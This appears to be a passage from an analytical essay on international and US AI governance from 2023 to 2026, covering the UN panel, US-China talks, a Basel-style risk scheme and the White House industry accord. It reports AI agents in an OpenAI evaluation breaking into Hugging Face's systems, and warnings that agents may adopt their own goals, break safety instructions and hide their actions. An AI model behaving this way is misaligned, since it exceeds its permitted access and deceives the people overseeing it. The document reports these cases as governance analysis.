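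The UN panel's annual reports may be too infrequent to keep up with AI. The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of between three and eight from one report to the next.

The briefs are meant to fill that gap, and the first came quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an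 environment that allows it. All three were present in a real system. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

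Two months from incident to assessment is fast for the UN. But the Assembly confined the panel to non-military AI, so it cannot study accidental war or the arms race, which were central to the essay. If Bremmer and Suleyman are right that almost all AI is dual-use, this boundary will be hard to keep, because an agent that can break into a company's servers may also be able to break into an army's.

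The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is older than the UN panel. It grew out of work that governments backed after Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The report deals with the risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel, which every UN member had a part in appointing, covers a much wider range of subjects, from farming to child safety. The two overlap heavily on the risks that most concerned Bremmer and Suleyman, and the report had appeared in full twice before the UN panel published anything.

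### Two days in Geneva

The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting created by the same resolution. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Technology companies attended, but there was no agreement for them to sign, and the meeting's formal product is a summary by its two co-chairs. Before the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, governments are to start seeking "common understandings" on priorities through what the resolution describes as intergovernmental consultations.

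The analysis, by three legal scholars, found little agreement among the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The joint statement from China and the Group of 77 developing countries did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did the statements from Japan and Türkiye. Few delegations suggested where states might deal with threats to peace and security. Universal access to AI was the recurring theme, and the scholars think it could lead to real commitments.

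Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted poorer countries to benefit, but two of their three institutions were meant to stop dangerous systems from spreading. Most of the governments in Geneva were more worried about being left without AI. A containment agreement would probably have to offer them access to safe systems in return, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power. The essay does not explore such a bargain.

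Even the consensus on process broke down within months. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Its mild text affirmed the UN's role in civilian AI and supported the panel and the Dialogue. The EU objected that Russia was trying to steer a coming review of UN digital policy before discussions had begun, and Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

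This dispute over a text with so little in it is evidence against Eurasia Group's hope that AI governance could work "largely above" geopolitics. It also matters in practice, because in that same review, during the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that the United States and China would hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a real but narrow commitment, and neither country can check whether the other keeps it.

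The mood was poor by the summer of 2026, when Brookings titled its briefing for a 23 July meeting *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Then, during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its subject is broader than the name suggests. President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), it is a "dialogue on artificial intelligence", with the next round in November.

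China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the news report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) says the summit produced few breakthroughs. It contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control.

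On 28 September, three days after the visit ended, Bremmer argued in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation over AI rather than cooperation. In 2023 he had thought the spread of powerful models would give both a reason to work together.

Even if he is right about the direction, the channel can still be worth having, because rivals need a way to explain accidents more than friends do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972. A hotline reduces the danger that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, though it doesn't make accidents less likely.

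The published terms lack the inspection that the essay called for. They include no monitoring of chips or data centres, and researchers still discuss such checks mostly as proposals. Mehta, for instance, leaves hardware verification to future work. The terms also leave out companies, and Bremmer and Suleyman have a point that companies should be included. The Hugging Face break-in started inside a private company's evaluation, and a government can share with other governments only what a company has told it or what it has found out for itself.

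### In place of a stability board

No international body seems to have anything like the powers that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for their Geotechnology Stability Board. An order to take down a model would have to be binding, but Chesterman described international responses to AI in October 2026 as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

The Hugging Face incident was the kind of cross-border emergency the board was supposed to handle, so it is a useful test of the design. The board's most striking power, removing dangerous open models from the internet, would have been useless because OpenAI was still testing the agents and nobody had uploaded them. A board could have helped by warning other platforms and collecting evidence, which requires much less authority than censorship.

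Mehta's scheme, which adapts bank-capital rules for AI developers, is aimed at this kind of case because it covers models that laboratories use internally. Under Basel III, the international banking standards that followed the 2008 crisis, a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta replaces capital with safety work, so the more damage a model could do, the more its developer must test it and the more tightly they must isolate it.

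In Mehta's worked example, about 400 researchers at a large laboratory use a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It scores 0.70 for autonomy, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and 0.15 for reach, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The best estimate of its risk is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The regulator uses the top of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, even though the previous estimate was below that threshold. When a developer reveals less, the ranges are wider and the treatment is therefore stricter.

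The result appears to come from the uncertainty about reach, although Mehta attributes it to the laboratory's incomplete disclosure of the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. With autonomy at its maximum and reach at its best estimate, the figure is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. With reach at its maximum and autonomy at its best estimate, it is 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Full disclosure of the tools would therefore not have helped this developer. The thresholds are only illustrative, but the example shows how much could depend on whether an official puts a model's reach at 0.15 or 0.25, and nobody yet has a good way to measure reach.

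Mehta's treatment of testing is more convincing. Evaluators in the example have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the model misbehave, but Mehta discounts hours by testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model. The company's own team worked 1,200 hours, which count as 360 at a weight of 0.3. A national safety institute worked 80 hours through a restricted interface, which count as 32. An outside contractor's work brings the total to 588, short of the required 1,000. The company could make up the missing 412 with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or with 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access. This would give it a reason to grant outsiders the access that Suleyman wanted for the scientific panel and the UN did not provide. The model in the example also loses its ability to write to production software until an independent audit.

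Companies would try to game such figures, as banks did. To limit this, the Basel rules set a floor for a bank's own risk estimate at 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula, and Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for the same purpose.

The Basel Committee sets standards that national supervisors apply, and Mehta wants a coordinator in each jurisdiction, starting with a voluntary pilot in the United States. Neither arrangement requires a world regulator. Mehta acknowledges that the two American agencies in the plan have no power to demand reports about AI incidents, and that the scheme depends on the major laboratories complying. It would not protect against an unknown person misusing a downloaded model, which is the threat the Geotechnology Stability Board was meant to handle.

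### From scratch, or from what exists?

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to build AI governance "from scratch", but Rotenberg immediately objected that much of it already existed. Two publications in 2024 developed the opposing view. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in the journal *International Affairs* that strengthening the existing, weak regime complex was the most realistic and desirable course, given rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international bodies.

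Matthijs Maas makes a similar case at book length in *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Chesterman reviews. Overlapping bodies can try different approaches and learn from one another. AI is also mostly used in places and industries that already have laws, though some need amending, such as maritime rules that define a ship as a vessel with a crew. Maas criticizes policy that rests on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions", a criticism that partly applies to technoprudentialism.

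Chesterman finds this picture too hopeful at a time when international law may have less legitimacy than ever. Chesterman thinks the main things missing are red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain, and rules that make every system traceable to a responsible person, company or state. Existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety. This division between new and existing law seems right, and it resembles what Suleyman conceded to Toner in 2023. It requires only a few new rules and perhaps one new body to oversee them.

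The weakest-link argument is the best reason to want a new institution, because the G7 and the OECD do not include China and so cannot cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models, however well they coordinate. The best reason for caution is how long the UN panel took. World leaders agreed to create it in September 2024, and its first report came out more than 21 months later. The panel has no power over anyone and the resolution setting it up passed without a vote, so a body that could order a model offline would take even longer.

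A crisis might speed up international cooperation. Chesterman points out that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war, while the treaty that protects the ozone layer is a rare case of governments acting quickly without a catastrophe. Bremmer had also expected that cooperation would probably take a shock or two. The break-in in the summer of 2026 was such a shock, and Trump and Xi reached their agreement within about two months. The timing fits the theory, but the governments did not present the channel as a response to the break-in, and they agreed only on a means of communication.

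Political attention can also fade before an institution is secure. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, several governments founded AI safety institutes. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that year's summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Some attendees thought the 2025 summit was more a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

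## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether companies or governments hold the power

Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to sign AI agreements because they believe that companies, not governments, control the technology. The political scientist Daniel Drezner had attacked that belief in late 2022, before their essay appeared. He objected to the 2021 idea of a technopolar world, and particularly to Bremmer's suggestion, which he called "bonkers", that people should think of the biggest technology companies as similar to states.

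### Who can coerce whom

Drezner's *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* cited examples from the previous year's news of states giving orders to companies. The Chinese government had tightened its control over its technology sector, and a TikTok insider told *The Washington Post* that Beijing would rather see the company die than be sold. The United States had restricted chip exports to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Elon Musk, the new owner of Twitter, had publicly accepted the EU's coming rules for online platforms. He had also needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which gave American officials a reason to consider a national security review. Drezner thinks capital often depends on the state, the reverse of the usual Marxist claim.

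The chip controls are the best of these examples, because a government put its own aims ahead of the profits of some of its country's largest companies. China is a weaker example than it seems, because Bremmer and Suleyman treat it as a possible exception. Drezner also cites Meta's falling share price, but investors and young users caused the fall, not governments. The fall was also temporary, and by 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was drafting an AI accord for the American president to sign.

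Bremmer's best answer is that a company can shape a technology without being able to resist a government. A government can fine OpenAI, but OpenAI decided to build ChatGPT, what the model would refuse to do and when to release it. In most industries this hardly matters, because governments can order a recall, as they do with cars. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the parameters, so the decision to release it matters more than any power to punish the developer afterwards.

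One of Bremmer's examples is Starlink, the satellite network of Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. According to Bremmer's account for GZERO Media, Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval forces, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. The US government had many ways to hurt SpaceX, but it could hardly have used them in time for the attack.

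This answer supports a weaker claim than the one Drezner attacked. A company that acts first in an area where a government can make the final decision is not much like a state. The weaker claim also leads to a different remedy. If companies' advantage is that they learn and decide things early, governments need early information and the power to delay a release, neither of which requires companies to sign a treaty.

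### From rivals to partners

Bremmer revised his thesis in May 2025 in "The Technopolar Paradox", another *Foreign Affairs* essay, whose subtitle refers to a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power. He wrote in a summary for GZERO Media that neither companies nor governments had simply won. Governments fought back with export bans and industrial policy, which hurt globalist companies such as Apple and helped national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir. Drezner had already made much of this argument.

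But Bremmer argues that some technology leaders in the United States then set out to take over the government. He had once called Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen techno-utopians. They turned to the state partly because AI and other advanced technologies cannot grow without government support. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024 and received wide authority over federal agencies while still running his companies. Bremmer fears a hybrid system in which public institutions serve a small technological elite. In China, companies serve the Communist Party. He expects the two systems to become more alike in practice because both put power and control ahead of consent.

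Musk's case soon showed how unstable the fusion of corporate and state power could be. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and about a week later, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. The president's ability to threaten the alliance so abruptly suggests that the state is still the stronger partner.

Bremmer's revised thesis weakens the case for making companies parties to AI agreements. In the 2023 proposal, companies supply knowledge and states keep a final veto. If a few executives already influence how Washington uses its veto, signing would give them a second way to influence the same negotiation. Chinese companies' signatures would add little to Beijing's if Beijing controls those companies. Companies would be most useful as separate parties where they are independent of their governments, and Bremmer now thinks that independence is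 becoming rarer in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. He does not return to the question of company signatories in his summary.

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) offers a way to sort such cases by whether companies and states each strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four combinations. A company can weaken a state by threatening to relocate or by keeping a model's design secret, and strengthen it by supplying surveillance tools or weapons. A state can weaken companies through antitrust cases, compulsory safety tests or control of the electricity grid, and strengthen them with subsidies and priority access to chips. Drezner's examples mostly show states weakening companies, Bremmer's early ones show companies weakening or bypassing states, and in a fusion each strengthens the other.

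The framework doesn't measure how much power any of these acts gives, and the same act can have opposite effects on different companies. For instance, export controls cost Nvidia sales in China but may protect American AI developers from Chinese competitors.

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) helps explain why states treat these companies so inconsistently. States want sovereignty over AI, which they pursue through regulation. They also want sovereignty through AI, using it to fight, police and collect taxes, and they usually need private companies' models and chips to do so. A government that depends on a supplier has reason both to treat it gently and to fight over the terms of supply. Srivastava and Bullock therefore expect states and companies to cooperate and conflict at the same time, and do not expect companies to replace states.

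### Two models withdrawn

The American government's dealings with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fit that expectation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic sued.

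Anthropic kept its conditions and lost a customer. The government punished Anthropic but did not get the terms it had asked for. It could risk the dispute because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Competition between companies thus gives a government some of the control that Bremmer and Suleyman say it lacks.

In June the government went further with an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing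 System* (October 2026), published by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The label is fair in one respect, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to ask for permission first. But a proper licence has published criteria and usually a right of appeal. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticising the present patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

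The withdrawal contradicts the essay on an important point. Bremmer and Suleyman doubted that governments could slow AI down, but in June a single department used an existing power to hold back two leading models. It could do this because Anthropic sells access to its models and does not publish their parameters. The order would not have worked on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

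### The accord of 29 September

Less than three months after Anthropic's models returned, the same administration settled on self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The agreement came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while Basu (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

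The agreement has four steps, which The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes in most detail:

1. Each company uses internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
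2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangements and receives the reports.

Some of this was already in the July 2023 pledges to the Biden administration. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations replaced them, but three years later Congress had not passed such rules. The main additions in 2026 are that outsiders are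 to examine a company's system of controls as well as its models, and that directors are to hear the results.

Set beside the essay, the accord matches the demand for signatures and little else:

| What the essay called for | What the accord provides |
| --- | --- |
| Companies sign agreements on AI | Six companies signed |
| States are parties too, above all the United States and China | Trump is the only signatory from a government |
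| Members find it hard to leave | No legal force, penalties or timetable |
| States keep a final veto | Companies run the controls and engage the auditors |
| Rules cover every country and the whole supply chain | Five American developers and one American chip designer |
| Developers prove that their systems are safe | Auditors check that companies' controls work |

An auditor could find that every control works as designed and still not know whether the model is safe, because the controls may not cover the danger that matters.

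Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry, quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish companies that broke the agreement, but added that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". A court might, for example, use the four steps as a standard of reasonable care. Companies can face ordinary lawsuits regardless of the agreement, and Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

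The industry also wrote the first draft. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), citing reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping a week earlier. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text.

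The state's veto does not protect against regulatory capture if the state does not want to use it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Structural power, as Srivastava and Bullock use the term, includes the ability to decide which proposals come up for a decision. Whoever writes the first draft has some of that power, and Zuckerberg's draft led to an accord with no fines or government inspectors.

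Politicians defended the arrangement with two of the essay's own premises, that AI advances quickly and that companies hold the expertise. Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Trump said it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they were so complex. Bremmer and Suleyman had used these premises to argue for shared regulation with a state veto, but politicians can also use them as an excuse for leaving companies alone. Trump's argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the accord's external evaluators would have little to do if nobody outside a company could examine its models.

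The case for the accord is that it went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, faster than any legislature works, and that its last paragraph acknowledges that governments may later turn the steps into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions of governance open. Critics doubted that companies should police themselves at all. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

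The US government could still add some supervision. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people. In *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Carter (2026) reports that Trump announced the force in early October, with Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, so it would have the authority to follow up on the companies' promises if Trump gave it that task.

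David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the White House lunch "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". The lunch involved one government and founded nothing comparable to the IMF, which came out of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference of 44 countries. The IMF is one of the models for technoprudentialism.

Other governments wanted more, and New Vision reports that by 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. In November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Bremmer and Suleyman would agree, but the declaration leaves open whether companies should help decide the rules or only follow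 them.

### What the companies want

The essay often treats the companies as a group that one seat could represent. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy proposals of five developers and found that in 2026 the companies disagreed about how much power governments should have over them.

Anthropic wants an agency that can test frontier models and block a release that risks catastrophe. It also suggests assigning assessors to companies at random, so that developers cannot choose lenient ones. Another of its suggestions is a treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement. OpenAI wants to strengthen the government's existing testing centre but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Google proposes a body funded by industry and supervised by government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would certify the model themselves and submit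 that certification to the body.

Meta rejects review before release and warns that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. Instead, it offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Its policy statement does not mention external audits, although the accord that Zuckerberg drafted includes them.

Anthropic would therefore use a seat to give very different advice from Meta. Its advice might even lead to stricter rules than the American government wants, whereas the usual fear of capture is that companies will weaken the rules, though strict rules also favour large companies. Governments can learn all these positions by asking, and because the companies disagree, officials have good reason to consult several of them and make the decision themselves.

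### Bremmer and Suleyman since the essay

On 31 August 2026, after the June order and before the accord, Bremmer (2026) wrote in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* that almost nobody was governing AI in the United States, although it had become one of the country's most charged political issues. The government had taken two models off the market two months earlier, but a government can intervene in one case without having rules that let other companies know what to expect. Drezner's view that governments hold the power is therefore compatible with Bremmer's view that Washington is not using it to govern.

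Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft in March 2024, taking much of the staff with him. Microsoft builds its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman describes his aim at Microsoft as "humanist superintelligence", and in September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

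These are strict rules for models, but Microsoft has no obligation to anyone else to follow them, since it wrote the code and can change it. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027. The White House accord is less specific about how a model should behave, but it at least provides for an outside auditor.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed that accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Microsoft's 2023 policy blueprint, which Pielemeier and colleagues still use as the statement of its position, called for government licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them. Its absence from the accord therefore need not mean that the company wants less regulation.
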